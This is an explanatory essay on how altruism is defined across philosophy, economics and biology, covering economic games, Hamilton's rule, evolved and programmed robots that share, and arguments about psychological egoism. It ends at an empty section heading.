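# Altruism as a costly act that benefits others, and attempts to build purely altruistic agents

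## What an altruistic act is

In everyday speech, altruism means giving up something of one's own for someone else's good and expecting nothing back. For example, a woman might push an unsigned envelope containing fifty euros through the door of a stranger who has just lost his job. Most people would call the gift altruistic. It leaves her fifty euros poorer and him fifty euros richer, and he cannot thank or repay her because he cannot find out who she is. An observer could check all of that. Presumably she also wanted to help him, which is much harder to check. Biologists, economists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about which of these facts makes the gift altruistic.

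The French philosopher Auguste Comte coined the word *altruisme* in 1851 (Dixon 2015, *Altruism*). It goes back to the Latin *alter*, "other". Comte used it for the social instincts that aim at other people's good, which he placed towards the front of the brain and wanted to prevail over egoism. In 1879 the English philosopher Herbert Spencer applied the word to actions rather than instincts. He used it for all action that "in the normal course of things, benefits others instead of benefiting self", and was willing to count a single-celled organism splitting in two.

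### Costly acts that benefit others

Modern behavioural definitions are closer to Spencer's than to Comte's. In their 2003 *Nature* review, *The nature of human altruism*, Fehr and Fischbacher define altruism as "costly acts that confer economic benefits on other individuals", and they state that this definition is behavioural, not psychological. The woman's gift of fifty euros therefore qualifies, whatever her reasons for giving it.

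Fehr and Fischbacher give no reason for leaving motives out of their definition, but some likely reasons are easy to guess. According to Schefczyk and Peacock (2010), in *Altruism as a Thick Concept*, economists want a concept whose instances they can observe in an empirical study, and motives are hard to observe. Clavien and Chapuisat (2013), in *Altruism across disciplines*, suspect that the old dispute over whether anyone acts from purely altruistic motives may never end, because it is so difficult to show that no self-directed motive, perhaps an unconscious one, lies behind a kind act. Behaviour was also enough for Fehr and Fischbacher's purpose, which was to argue against the view that human beings pursue only their own gain. If people reliably give money to benefit strangers, that view is in doubt, whatever the givers felt.

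Their main example is what they call strong reciprocity, a readiness to reward people who cooperate and punish people who break norms, at one's own expense and without economic gain. They distinguish it from reciprocal altruism, the biological term for help that benefits the helper in the long run because the other party returns it. The distinction is needed because the phrase "costly acts" leaves open whether a cost still counts once the actor has recovered it.

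Experimenters measure the cost in money. A player's *payoff* is what the player gains or loses from an outcome, leaving out any value he or she places on what happens to other people. In the *dictator game*, the experimenter gives one player, the dictator, a sum to divide with a second player, who must accept the division. A dictator who starts with ten units and gives away three has a payoff of seven. Helping the other player cost him three units, and that player can do nothing to him in return. Anonymity removes most of the remaining selfish reasons for giving. In the experiments that Fehr and Fischbacher review, the players never learned whom they were playing with, and in several the experimenter could not see individual choices either.

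In the ultimatum game, unlike the dictator game, the second player can refuse the offer, and then both get nothing. Responders very probably refuse any offer below a quarter of the sum, most proposers seem to understand this, and an equal split is often the most common offer. Dictators give much less on average. Some of the generosity in the ultimatum game is therefore prudence, and the money that dictators give is better evidence of altruism in the behavioural sense. Dictators also transfer less when each unit the recipient gets costs them more.

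### Four notions and four cases

Researchers also discuss altruism outside money games, and Clavien and Chapuisat found four different concepts called "altruism".

Philosophers and psychologists are the main users of the concept of *psychological altruism*. In this sense, an action is altruistic if it results only from motivations directed towards improving others' interests and welfare. An action caused even partly by a desire for pleasure, power or honour, or by a wish to avoid pain, does not qualify. The action does not have to succeed and, as they word the definition, it does not have to carry a cost.

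In evolutionary biology, a behaviour counts as *reproductive altruism* if it increases other organisms' fitness, meaning their rate of survival and reproduction, and permanently decreases the actor's own. The word "permanently" excludes many apparent sacrifices. In some spiders and mantises, for example, the female eats the male during or just after mating. If food is scarce and the male has little chance of finding further mates, he may leave more offspring by not trying to escape, and in that case he is not an altruist.

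*Behavioural altruism* is also defined by outcomes, but the costs and benefits can be of any kind. The agent must bear some cost, somebody else must benefit from what she does, and she must have no foreseeable way of getting compensating benefits from it. This is close to Fehr and Fischbacher's definition with the clause about returns added and the word "economic" removed.

Finally, *preference altruism* is the looser of the two notions that concern motives. An action counts if the agent does it out of a preference for furthering other people's interests and welfare, at some cost to herself. The preference can have any source, such as empathy, a desire to enforce a social norm, or a demand for some inner reward.

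Clavien and Chapuisat describe reproductive altruism as a special case of behavioural altruism, and psychological altruism as a special case of preference altruism. The second claim does not quite follow from their wording, because preference altruism requires a cost and psychological altruism does not. Someone on a pleasant walk who gives a lost stranger directions purely out of concern for him, and loses nothing by it, meets the condition for psychological altruism but not the one for preference altruism. In daily life the gap is small, since most help requires the helper to give something up. It is much wider for an agent that cares only about another's good, because it is unclear what such an agent has to lose.

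Four cases show how much the notions can differ: a worker bee; the woman with the envelope; a man who makes the same gift in public because he wants praise; and a passer-by who jumps into a river to save a drowning stranger but injures herself and fails.

| Case | Psychological | Reproductive | Behavioural | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker bee | No, if its behaviour is automatic | Yes | Yes | No, if its behaviour is automatic |
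| Anonymous donor | Only if no self-directed motive plays a part | A gift of money does not show it | Yes | Yes, if she gives because she prefers that others fare better |
| Donor who seeks praise | No | A gift of money does not show it | No, if he can foresee praise that makes up for the gift | Doubtful |
| Rescuer who fails | Yes, if concern for the victim alone moved her | No | No | Yes, if she acted on a preference for his good |

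The vast majority of honeybee workers never reproduce, and spend their lives rearing and defending the queen's offspring. The biologist William Hamilton explained how natural selection could produce such workers: genes for helping can spread if the help tends to go to individuals who carry copies of the same genes, typically close relatives. His explanation doesn't depend on what a bee thinks. The bee's entries in the motive columns rest on *The Ways of Altruism* (Piccinini and Schulz, 2018), which classifies reflexes and other automatic responses as neither altruistic nor egoistic because they involve no representation of a goal, and describes social insects as choosing their behaviour in relatively automatic and rigid ways. Those two entries would need to be reconsidered if bees turned out to represent goals.

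Money is a poor proxy for fitness, so nobody can tell how a gift of fifty euros affects the anonymous donor's lifetime reproduction, or whether it counts as reproductive altruism. Clavien and Chapuisat give the example of a person who forgoes luxuries and periodically sends the extra money to charity. If she does this because she expects a warm glow (the pleasure of having given) or hopes to improve her chances of Paradise, she is still a preference altruist but not a psychological one.

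Whether a donor who wants praise is an altruist depends largely on how altruism is defined. Clavien and Chapuisat include benefits of any kind, so praise he can foresee counts against him if it makes up for what he gave. On Fehr and Fischbacher's bare definition he still looks like an altruist, because he has lost money and the recipient has gained economically. They recognize that reputation matters, though, and report an experiment in which donors helped in 37% of cases when they could not acquire a reputation and in 74% when they could. Whether the man is a preference altruist is harder to say. If he wants only praise, he has no preference for the recipient's welfare to act on. But one might say the same of someone who gives only to get into Paradise, and Clavien and Chapuisat count that person as a preference altruist. They do require a robust preference, which might distinguish a man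 who keeps giving after the audience has left from one who stops, but they do not say exactly how robust it must be.

The failed rescuer is the hardest case for the behavioural definition. She bears a cost but nobody benefits, so under the definition her act is not altruistic, even if she died in the attempt. Schefczyk and Peacock add two more awkward examples. In the first, someone leaves a cherished book on a bus by mistake, and a stranger takes it home and enjoys it. The act is costly to one person and benefits another, so it fits the definition even though it was an accident. In the second, someone helps a stranger out of a burning house and unexpectedly receives a reward that outweighs the risk and effort. The rescue then has no net cost, but it still seems altruistic.

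Schefczyk and Peacock instead judge the act by what the agent could reasonably expect. She must have good enough reasons for believing that the act will benefit others, she must reasonably expect to bear a net cost, and she must have the goal of benefiting another at her own expense. The last condition rules out the book on the bus. Clavien and Chapuisat's word "foreseeable" already deals with the surprise reward, but they don't qualify the benefit in the same way, so their behavioural category excludes the failed rescuer but can include the rewarded one. Adding that qualification would still leave a mostly behavioural definition. The goal condition is a bigger change, and Schefczyk and Peacock acknowledge that it makes their definition no longer behavioural. Anyone who uses their definition has to infer people's goals from their actions and the circumstances.

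### From behaviour to motive

Researchers who define altruism by behaviour still tend to talk about motives, which can cause confusion. Clavien and Chapuisat's first example is Fehr and Fischbacher, who they say define altruism by behaviour and then write on the same page that "a combination of altruistic and selfish concerns" motivates strong reciprocators. Altruistic motives lead these people to cooperate and punish in one-off encounters, and selfish motives lead them to do more of both when they will meet the same partner again or can build a reputation. Clavien and Chapuisat say they cannot tell whether Fehr and Fischbacher are discussing outcomes or motives.

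The page reference is wrong. The definition is on page 785 of the journal, and the passage about motives is on page 788, after the experiments on repeated play and reputation that it is meant to explain. (Motives also come up on page 785, but only in the remark that several different ones can lie behind most altruistic behaviour in real life, which is why laboratory work is useful.) It is also reasonable to define altruism by behaviour and then ask what causes it. Schefczyk and Peacock reject the behavioural definition, but they grant that researchers can leave motives out of the definition and keep them in the theory. Fehr and Fischbacher's theory also yields a prediction. If people weigh a concern for others against a concern for themselves, they should help less when helping costs more, and participants in dictator games did give less when the price of giving was higher.

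If altruism is a property of acts, "altruistic motives" can only mean motives that tend to produce such acts. That use is defensible, but it invites readers to picture kindness, and Fehr and Fischbacher themselves helped to show that kindness may have little to do with it. *The Neural Basis of Altruistic Punishment* (2004), which they wrote with de Quervain and other colleagues, describes an experiment in which one player could entrust ten units to another. The experimenter quadrupled the sum, and the second player could then send back half of what he held or keep it all. A player whose trust had been abused could pay to punish the other, losing one unit for every two he took away. Twelve of the fourteen men whose results the team analysed did so. Brain scans showed that the men who spent more on punishing had more activity in the caudate nucleus, a region that helps to process rewards.

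De Quervain and colleagues concluded that people get satisfaction from punishing cheats. Such punishment is altruistic by its consequences, they write, because it costs the punisher something and makes the cheat more likely to behave well with his next partner, but their results suggest that it is not altruistic in the psychological sense. The brain evidence is weak because the study had only fourteen subjects, all of them men, but the distinction between the two senses is clear and does not depend on it. Clavien and Chapuisat therefore have a fair point about a loose phrase, but their criticism is unfair if they mean that Fehr and Fischbacher could not distinguish outcomes from motives.

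They have a better case against the same group's use of the word "biological". De Quervain and colleagues apply it to the definition by consequences, although biologists measure the cost in lifetime reproduction and the experimenters measured it in money. Peacock, Schefczyk and Schaber (2005) made a more radical criticism in *Altruism and the Indispensability of Motives*. They also found inconsistencies in Fehr's usage, and argued that no purely behavioural definition can work because altruism has to involve the actor's motives. The book on the bus is a better argument for that conclusion than inconsistent usage, which can't establish it.

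### Payoff and reward in a learning agent

A dispute about motives looks different when the actor is a computer program, because someone has specified what the program should pursue. Most artificial altruists that researchers have built learn by trial and error, a method called *reinforcement learning*. The program that acts is called the *agent*. At each step it observes its situation, takes an action, and then receives a number, the *reward*, from a formula the designer chose. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, often by giving each possible action a probability. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the total reward over time. Later rewards usually count for somewhat less, so the total is a sum such as r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. "Reward" is a technical term and does not imply that the agent enjoys anything.

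In the dictator game, such an agent has ten units to divide between itself and a recipient. If it gives away *g* units, its own payoff is 10 − *g* and the recipient's is *g*. If the designer sets the reward equal to the agent's own payoff, the agent learns to keep everything. If the reward is instead the agent's own payoff plus *w* times the recipient's, it equals 10 + (*w* − 1)*g*, so the agent still keeps everything if *w* is below 1 and gives everything away if *w* is above 1.

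The designer can also leave the agent's own payoff out of the formula and reward it with *g* alone. The agent then learns to give away all ten units. This costs the agent its entire payoff but no reward, since no other division would have earned it a higher reward.

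## What counts as a cost and as a benefit

The agent that gives away all ten units bears a large cost by one measure and none by another, and the same problem arises with people and animals. Calling an act costly means little unless we specify how the cost is measured, over what period, and against what alternative. The phrase "benefits others" is just as imprecise.

### Currency, period and alternative

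Money, effort, risk and offspring have no fixed exchange rate. A woman who spends her Saturday carrying a neighbour's furniture spends effort but no money. A man who pulls a child out of the road and walks away unhurt loses only a few seconds, but the risk he took is probably a cost too, since most people would pay to avoid it. Experimenters use money mostly because they can hand it out and count it afterwards, while biologists count offspring.

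Biologists also count costs and benefits over a whole lifetime. West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) defend this practice in *Social semantics*, a review of the terms biologists use for cooperation. They argue that helping can evolve in two very different ways. It may eventually leave the helper with more offspring, for example by enlarging a group that protects it. Or it may leave the helper with fewer offspring but help relatives who carry the same genes. A biologist who counted only short-term effects could not tell these apart, and might look for relatives to explain help that benefits the helper.

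In laboratory experiments, researchers usually count costs and benefits only until the game ends, which can leave out later gains. Fehr and Fischbacher ran a series of ten ultimatum games in which each responder met a new proposer every time, with ten units to divide. When proposers could not see how the responder had behaved before, the lowest offer that responders who started in this condition would accept was about three units on average. When proposers could see earlier refusals, the figure rose to more than four, and 82% of responders raised their minimum. Refusing an offer of three and a half units costs the responder that amount in that game, but a reputation for toughness brings better offers later, so the refusal may leave the responder better off over all ten games.

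Fehr and Fischbacher conclude that people understand when a reputation benefits them, so their refusals in the anonymous games are not a simple mistake. This answers one objection well, but Clavien and Chapuisat raise another. People may bring into the laboratory a habit that usually benefits them outside it, since generosity is a good way to make friends. They quote Gintis and colleagues, prominent defenders of strong reciprocity, as accepting that it could not have evolved unless it raised individual fitness. If so, strong reciprocity is altruistic if its effects are measured at the end of the game, but not if they are measured over a lifetime.

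What an act is compared with matters as much as the period over which its effects are counted. Suppose one of two players can pay ten units into a pot, and the experimenter triples the money and splits it equally. Each player receives fifteen, so the one who paid gains five units and her partner gains fifteen. She gains less than her partner but more than if she had kept her money. The biologist David Sloan Wilson and his colleagues call such behaviour "weakly altruistic", because it lowers the actor's fitness relative to the other members of her group. West and colleagues object that this label can cover plain self-interest. A gene spreads if its carriers do well compared with the whole breeding population, which they can do even if they do worse than their immediate partners.

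West and colleagues make the same objection to several models of human cooperation, where the self-interest is harder to see. Suppose four people have one unit each, and one of them contributes hers to the group, where it doubles and is shared equally among all four. She ends with half a unit and the others with one and a half. Suppose also that groups in which nobody contributes have only three-tenths of the reproductive success of groups like hers. In West and colleagues' model, a person's fitness is her share of the group's resources multiplied by the group's success, so hers is 0.1 (a tenth of five units, times one). If she had kept her unit, it would have been 0.075 (a quarter, times 0.3). Contributing therefore raises her fitness even though it leaves her with fewer resources. West and colleagues say that the simulations leave the relative importance of direct and indirect benefits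 unclear, and they do not claim that this effect accounts for all the cooperation in such models.

### Intended, expected and actual benefits

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* measures costs and benefits in expected offspring, where "expected" refers to a statistical average, not to what the animal anticipates. If a bird's alarm call saves its neighbours on average, calling benefits them, even when a hawk still catches one. Biologists can therefore ignore the failed rescuer, because they classify kinds of behaviour, not single acts. This is harder with people, because a plunge into a river could be classed as a "rescue attempt" or as a "rescue attempt by a poor swimmer", and the average benefit may differ a lot between the two.

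Biologists still need to distinguish help from lucky side effects. An elephant's dung is very useful to a dung beetle, but West and colleagues would not call the elephant cooperative. They reserve "cooperation" for behaviour that natural selection favours at least partly because of its effect on the recipient. This criterion partly serves the purpose that intention serves when we judge people.

Even when the giver's intention is known, someone still has to judge whether the act was a benefit. A father gives up his holidays for ten years to pay for his daughter's legal training, and she turns out to hate the law. He thinks he helped her, but she thinks she lost ten years because of him. An economist who looked only at her salary would agree with him. If her view decides, his sacrifice harmed her, so it was not altruistic under the behavioural definition, however much he gave up. It may still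 be altruistic in the psychological sense.

West and colleagues classify behaviour that costs the actor and harms the recipient as spite. The label doesn't apply to the father's miscalculation, because their scheme covers only behaviour that natural selection has favoured. His example does show that "benefit" in a human case usually means somebody's judgement of a benefit, whereas biologists can measure reproductive benefit by counting offspring.

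### Help that is free or repaid

Biologists disagree on whether help that costs the helper nothing, such as giving directions to a lost stranger, can be altruistic. Foster (2008), in an encyclopedia entry on altruism, includes behaviour that has no effect on the actor's fitness as well as behaviour that lowers it. West and colleagues' table has only a plus and a minus for the actor, so it has no place for free help. Foster's definition is convenient when a cost is too small to measure, but it drops the requirement that altruism be costly, which most other definitions keep. In practice a cost of exactly zero is rare, because even giving directions takes half a minute, so whether help counts as free often depends on how small a loss one records.

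Help that the recipient returns years later is a more important case. The biologist Robert Trivers named it *reciprocal altruism* in *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971). He argued that natural selection could favour help between unrelated individuals, provided that selection also works against cheats who take help without returning it. His examples were cleaning symbioses, the warning cries of birds, and human beings.

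West and colleagues say that reciprocal altruism is not altruism, because it benefits both parties. Suppose a farmer gives a neighbour a day's work at harvest, which costs him one unit and is worth three to the neighbour, and the neighbour does the same for him five years later. The farmer is one unit down after the first harvest but two units up after five years. West and colleagues report that William Hamilton also thought reciprocal altruism was misnamed. They would prefer "reciprocity", but do not expect such a long-established name to change.

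Suppose a farmer works for a neighbour who dies before he can repay the work. On Clavien and Chapuisat's behavioural definition, the farmer is not an altruist if he could foresee repayment when he helped. If we count only what he actually gained and lost, he is an altruist because the neighbour happened to die. Biologists avoid the problem by averaging over many such cases. For a single human act, the foreseeable cost seems the better measure, because otherwise the farmer's generosity would depend on whether the neighbour lived long enough to repay him.

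### Punishing cheats

When people punish others at their own expense, the cost is easier to identify than the benefit. In a game that Fehr and Fischbacher describe, an allocator has 100 units and may give any part of them to a recipient who has nothing. A third player, who has 50 units, watches and can spend them to punish the allocator, who loses three units for each one spent. About 55% of third players punished allocators who gave away less than half, and they punished smaller gifts more heavily.

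If the third player spends ten units, the allocator loses thirty, and nobody in the game receives any of the forty. Any benefit goes to people whom the allocator will treat more fairly in future. Fehr and Fischbacher have some evidence for such an effect from a small ultimatum experiment with ten proposers, who met a different responder in each of ten rounds. After a refusal, proposers raised their next offer by 7% of the sum. So a responder who turns down 20 units out of 100 gives up 20, and the next responder can expect an offer about seven units higher. This benefits a stranger, and the behavioural definition does not require the benefit to exceed the cost. The definition also does not take into account the proposer's loss of 80 units.

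West and colleagues think researchers should work out whom punishment helps before calling it altruistic. It is selfish if the punisher gains by making his own group more cooperative. It is altruistic if it makes the cheat more cooperative towards the punisher's relatives, and spiteful if it works by harming those relatives' competitors. This advice makes sense in the study of evolution, but an experimenter who measures money over one game cannot follow it and would do better to say "costly punishment", a term the experiment can support.

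### Hamilton's rule

Hamilton worked out in 1964 when a gene for helping will spread. It does so if

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the number of offspring the actor loses by helping, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is the relatedness between them. Relatedness measures how much more alike two individuals are genetically than two random members of the population. It is 1 for clones, 1/2 for full siblings, 1/8 for cousins and 0 for strangers.

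Suppose that a bird gives up one chick of its own to help a full sibling raise more. A niece or nephew is half as likely as the bird's own chick to carry its copy of the gene for helping, so the gene spreads only if the sibling raises more than two extra chicks. With three extra chicks, *rb* is 1.5, which is greater than the cost *c* of 1. With two, *rb* equals *c* and the gene's frequency stays the same. If the bird helps a cousin instead, the cousin must raise more than eight extra chicks for the gene to spread.

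West and colleagues measure an altruist's cost in its own offspring, not its relatives', because the relatives' offspring make up for the gene's losses but not for the bird's. When Trivers first defined altruism, he counted the effects on relatives too. West and colleagues reply that altruism in that sense could never evolve unless the cost were only short-term.

Testing the rule on wild animals is difficult because it requires measuring all three quantities. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, used a long-term study of small birds that help rear other birds' young, and found that helping lowers the helpers' own chance of survival. They note that hardly anyone has tested the rule on vertebrates that breed this way.

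### Robots that evolved to share

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, avoided the problem of measuring costs and benefits by choosing the values. They simulated groups of eight small wheeled robots in an arena half a metre square, with eight food items to push to a white wall. A robot that delivered an item could keep the reward, worth *c*, or share it. If it shared, the other seven robots split a reward worth *b* and it got nothing. The cost of sharing was therefore *c*, the reward the robot gave up.

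A small neural network turned each robot's sensor readings into three outputs: two drove the wheels, and the third determined whether the robot shared food. The robot's genes were 33 numbers, initially random, that set the strengths of the network's connections. A robot's score was the food it kept plus the portions it received from others. Robots with higher scores were more likely to pass their genes to the next generation, with occasional mixing and random mutation.

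Each population had 200 groups and evolved for 500 generations. Waibel and colleagues controlled relatedness within groups by cloning. Eight identical robots had a relatedness of 1, eight robots picked at random had 0, and mixtures of clones had roughly 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. They combined these five levels with five ratios of cost to benefit and ran each of the 25 combinations 20 times. They used a physics simulation because they could not evolve real robots for hundreds of generations, but the team had earlier found that controllers evolved in simulation behave similarly in real robots.

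Under Hamilton's rule, sharing should spread when *r* is greater than *c*/*b*, and in every case it did. Below that point the robots shared very little, and well above it they shared nearly everything. Where *r* equalled *c*/*b*, they shared about half their food, as they had at the start, and populations differed from one another far more than they did above or below that point. This is expected if selection favoured neither sharing nor keeping, so that chance determined the outcome. Mutations probably caused the small amount of sharing below the threshold and the small amount of keeping above it.

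The match is impressive but not very surprising, because the rewards added up just as Hamilton's rule assumes. The benefit of a shared item never depended on how many others were sharing. Waibel and colleagues acknowledge that in nature it often does. Their experiment mainly tested whether the rule would fail when the genetics were complicated. In the two combinations they examined closely, more than 40% of single mutations changed a robot's foraging performance by over a quarter, and most mutations had different effects depending on the robot's other genes. The original rule still predicted the threshold correctly, even though it assumes small and independent effects.

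The experiment also shows why it matters which alternative sharing is compared with. Let *c* be 1 and *b* be 2, and let each robot in a group of eight clones deliver one item. Each robot scores 1 if all eight keep their items and 2 if all eight share. A robot that kept its item while the rest shared would score 3. A robot in the sharing group is thus better off than it would be in a selfish group, but worse off than if it alone had been selfish. Only the second comparison isolates the effect of the robot's own act, and it shows that sharing costs the robot 1 point.

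An earlier experiment from the same research group had a less exact cost. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes robots that could push small or large tokens. A small token rewarded only the robot that pushed it, while a large one needed at least two robots and rewarded all ten in the group. A robot that pushed a large token therefore also benefited, and its only cost was what it could have earned from small tokens in the same time. According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (2024), unrelated robots evolved to push small tokens and related ones to push large ones.

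*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016) reports a similar contrast in robots that had no memory and so could not repay anyone. Robots paired with their own clones evolved to help over 500 simulated generations. Robots paired with strangers did not, and helped less often than they would have by accident if they had been unable to see their partners.

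### Evolved parents and designed altruists

In all these experiments, the researchers defined success for the robots. Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) used no score in *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*. Their simulated agents moved about a grid, ate plants, lost energy, and died when it ran out. An agent with enough energy could reproduce, and its offspring inherited a slightly altered copy of its neural network. Agents could also give energy to a neighbour. The researchers made life harder for the young in various ways. They found that agents fed others more, and favoured their own offspring more, when being fed extended a young agent's life by more.

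The fit was much looser than in the 2011 experiment. Across all the runs, the benefit of being fed accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the logarithm of the amount of feeding. Feeding depended partly on parents' ability to recognise their offspring, but more on the young being born next to their parents. When Taylor-Davies and colleagues scattered newborns at random, the relationship weakened considerably.

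Some call a parent's feeding of its young altruistic because the parent gives up energy and gains nothing for its own survival. West and colleagues would probably disagree. They count an animal's own offspring that reach adulthood as part of its direct fitness, so a parent that raises more young by feeding them incurs no net cost, and the feeding is ordinary parental care.

Other engineers apply Hamilton's rule without using evolution. Butler and Egerstedt (2025), in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, program robots to follow it. Cost and benefit become losses and gains in progress towards each robot's goal, and relatedness becomes the importance of the other robot's task divided by the importance of the robot's own. In a simulation, two robots had to swap places and would normally have blocked each other. With the rule, they got past each other, and when one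 robot's task mattered less, that robot backed away from its own goal to let the other through. *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism* (2026) uses a similar condition for robots exploring risky ground. A robot may leave the path that would be best for it alone if the weighted benefit to the others is greater than the cost to itself.

This greatly changes what relatedness means. It can now exceed 1, which genetic relatedness cannot, and a robot will then accept a loss greater than the other's gain. Relatedness here works just like the weight *w* that a designer puts on the recipient's payoff in the dictator game. The problem of currency also remains. Butler and Egerstedt admit that the units of cost and benefit do not match in their introductory example, because one concerns a robot's speed towards its goal and the other concerns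 how that speed is changing.

### Altruism without a motive

These robots have no motive for helping, at least in the sense that matters for psychological altruism. In Waibel and colleagues' robots, a single output of a tiny network determines whether a robot shares food, and nothing in the network represents another robot's good. A definition that required a motive would exclude these robots, along with bacteria and probably bees. Leaving motives out lets biologists apply the same test to all three, and it let Waibel and colleagues check a prediction about altruism 500 times without first deciding what motives a robot has.

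The definition's drawback is that it cannot distinguish acts that look alike but have different causes. A punisher who wants revenge and one who wants only to protect the next victim may give up the same amount, and the definition then classifies them the same way. The difference matters for predicting behaviour as well as for praising it. A robot that evolved among clones cannot recognise them, so we can predict from its wiring that it would keep sharing if someone moved it into a group of strangers. Whether the vengeful punisher would also pay to compensate the victim depends on what he wanted, which we may not be able to infer from his record of costly acts.

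## Altruism and egoism

People often suspect that a generous act has a selfish motive. A woman who pushes fifty euros through a stranger's door may want to think well of herself, or to stop feeling guilty about her salary. Some people believe that everything anyone does has such a motive. This is one of three distinct views called egoism, each of which conflicts with a different notion of altruism.

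### Three kinds of egoism

*Psychological egoism* is the view that each person's only ultimate desire is for her own welfare. A desire is ultimate if she wants something for its own sake, and instrumental if she wants it only as a means to something else. A man who wants the bus to come only because he wants to get home has an instrumental desire. Psychological egoists accept that people want others to do well, but they think this desire is always instrumental, so they deny psychological altruism. They can still accept that people give money to strangers, but they explain it by the givers' desire for their own welfare.

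The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) defines *ethical egoism* as the doctrine that a person morally ought to do something if and only if, and because, it maximises that person's self-interest. Ethical egoists can admit that people sometimes act purely out of concern for others, but they deny that anyone has a duty to do so at a net cost to themselves. The opposite doctrine is ethical altruism, which holds that an act is right if its consequences are good for everyone except the actor. Ethical egoists would keep most of their promises, because people stop cooperating with those who break them. But this reasoning gives them no duty to save a drowning man if neither he nor anyone watching could ever repay them or retaliate.

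In the economic model of the self-regarding chooser, *homo economicus*, as Clavien and Chapuisat describe it, people maximise utility, which consists only of goods such as pleasure and money. People who valued only money would never make an anonymous gift, so the model conflicts with both behavioural and preference altruism. Clavien and Chapuisat find it hard to say who believes the model. Even Ken Binmore, who describes himself as a follower of Thomas Hobbes, accepts that people have sympathetic preferences, at least towards those close to them. Standard economic theory requires only that people have stable, ranked preferences, which could include a preference that a stranger do well.

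Gifts in the dictator game are evidence against the view that people care only about money, but not against psychological egoism, because a defender of egoism can say that people give for the good feeling it brings them, known as a "warm glow".

A single ultimate desire for something other than one's own welfare would refute psychological egoism, but that desire need not be altruistic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a madman whose ultimate desire is for chimpanzees to hold a tea party in a cathedral. He could arrange the party in his will, so he need not hope to enjoy it, and it would benefit nobody. If some people were like him and everyone else were an egoist, psychological egoism and psychological altruism would both be false.

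### The argument from one's own desires

The most familiar argument for psychological egoism needs no evidence about people at all:

1. Every voluntary act comes from a desire of the agent's own.
2. To act on one's own desire is to seek one's own satisfaction.
3. To seek one's own satisfaction is to serve oneself.
4. Therefore every voluntary act is self-interested.

The English bishop Joseph Butler identified the flaw in this argument in 1726. He wrote that if we call every desire "self-love" because it belongs to the person who has it, then no creature could act from anything else. *Psychological Egoism* (Feinberg, 1978) makes the same objection more fully. The first premise, that people act on their own desires, is a tautology, since my desires can't be somebody else's. We can use it to say whose desire led to the act, but whether the act is selfish depends on what the desire is for.

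The argument has a gap because it uses "satisfaction" in two senses. Suppose the woman with the envelope wants the stranger to be able to pay his rent. She gets what she wants when he pays it, even if she never hears about it and feels no pleasure. The second premise is true if satisfaction means getting what one wants, and the third is plausible if it means feeling pleased, but the argument needs one meaning for both.

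An egoist could defend the argument by defining self-interest as getting whatever one wants, but the conclusion would then be trivially true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism compares a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades with one who pushes a comrade onto it to save himself. Each does what he most wants, so they are equally selfish under this definition. We would make the same mistake if we called the learning agent selfish for maximising its own reward, because that reward is the number of units it gives to others.

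A related argument for egoism is that we usually feel pleased when we get what we want, so pleasure may be what we were after. Feinberg answers with William James's example of an ocean liner, which burns coal all the way across the Atlantic even though burning coal is not the purpose of the voyage. *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) distinguishes weak hedonism, the view that reaching a goal always brings pleasure, from strong hedonism, the view that pleasure is always the goal. Only the strong version rules out altruism, and it asserts what the egoist is supposed to prove.

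Butler also tried to use the point about pleasure to refute egoism. He argued that without an appetite for food, nobody would enjoy eating it more than swallowing a stone, so the pleasure presupposes a desire for something other than pleasure. Feinberg applies this argument to a story about Abraham Lincoln, who supposedly stopped a coach to rescue some piglets from a bog and then claimed he had done it only for his own peace of mind. According to Feinberg, the rescue could not have given Lincoln peace of mind unless he already cared about the piglets.

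As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson pointed out that Butler shows that the diner wants food, but not that he wants it for its own sake. He might want it because he wants pleasure. Butler therefore refutes a bad argument for egoism, but not egoism itself. Feinberg's reply to Lincoln has the same weakness. The old sow's terrible noise may have bothered Lincoln the way a car alarm bothers someone who doesn't care about the car. He would then have wanted the piglets out of the bog only so that he could stop thinking about them.

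### Hidden motives

The stronger case for egoism is that people are often wrong about their own motives. The National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) quotes the French moralist La Rochefoucauld, who thought that even the most disinterested love was a kind of bargain in which self-love hoped to come out ahead. A donor may sincerely believe that she wants only to help when she really wants gratitude or self-respect. Feinberg concedes that this argument contains no logical mistake, but he objects that egoists have little evidence for concluding that every apparent altruist is self-deceived just because people often are.

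Some egoists add that children learn to be kind through rewards and punishments. But even if a boy first shared his toys to earn praise, he may now want his friends to be happy for their own sake. To defend egoism, one would have to show that such desires fade once the rewards stop, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism, nobody has produced that evidence. Piccinini and Schulz give more weight to a desire's origins. The encyclopedia's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* reports that they still count an ultimate desire for another's good as altruistic if the person acquired it through rewards, but only "non-classically" so.

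Asking people about their motives will not settle the debate, because egoists claim that people don't know their own ultimate motives. Batson and Shaw propose observing what people do when two possible goals require different actions. They imagine Suzie, who is suddenly attentive one morning to her well-off colleague Frank. He wonders whether she likes him or only wants him to take her to a concert. That afternoon she receives two tickets in the post, walks past Frank and invites John. Her choice shows that her ultimate goal was the concert, which Frank could not have known from her friendliness that morning.

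By "altruism", Batson and Shaw mean psychological altruism, and they deliberately leave cost out of their definition. They point out that a high cost is poor evidence of a pure motive because some rewards grow with the cost. For example, a martyr gives up more than other people but can also expect more admiration, or a better place in heaven.

### Elaine and the electric shocks

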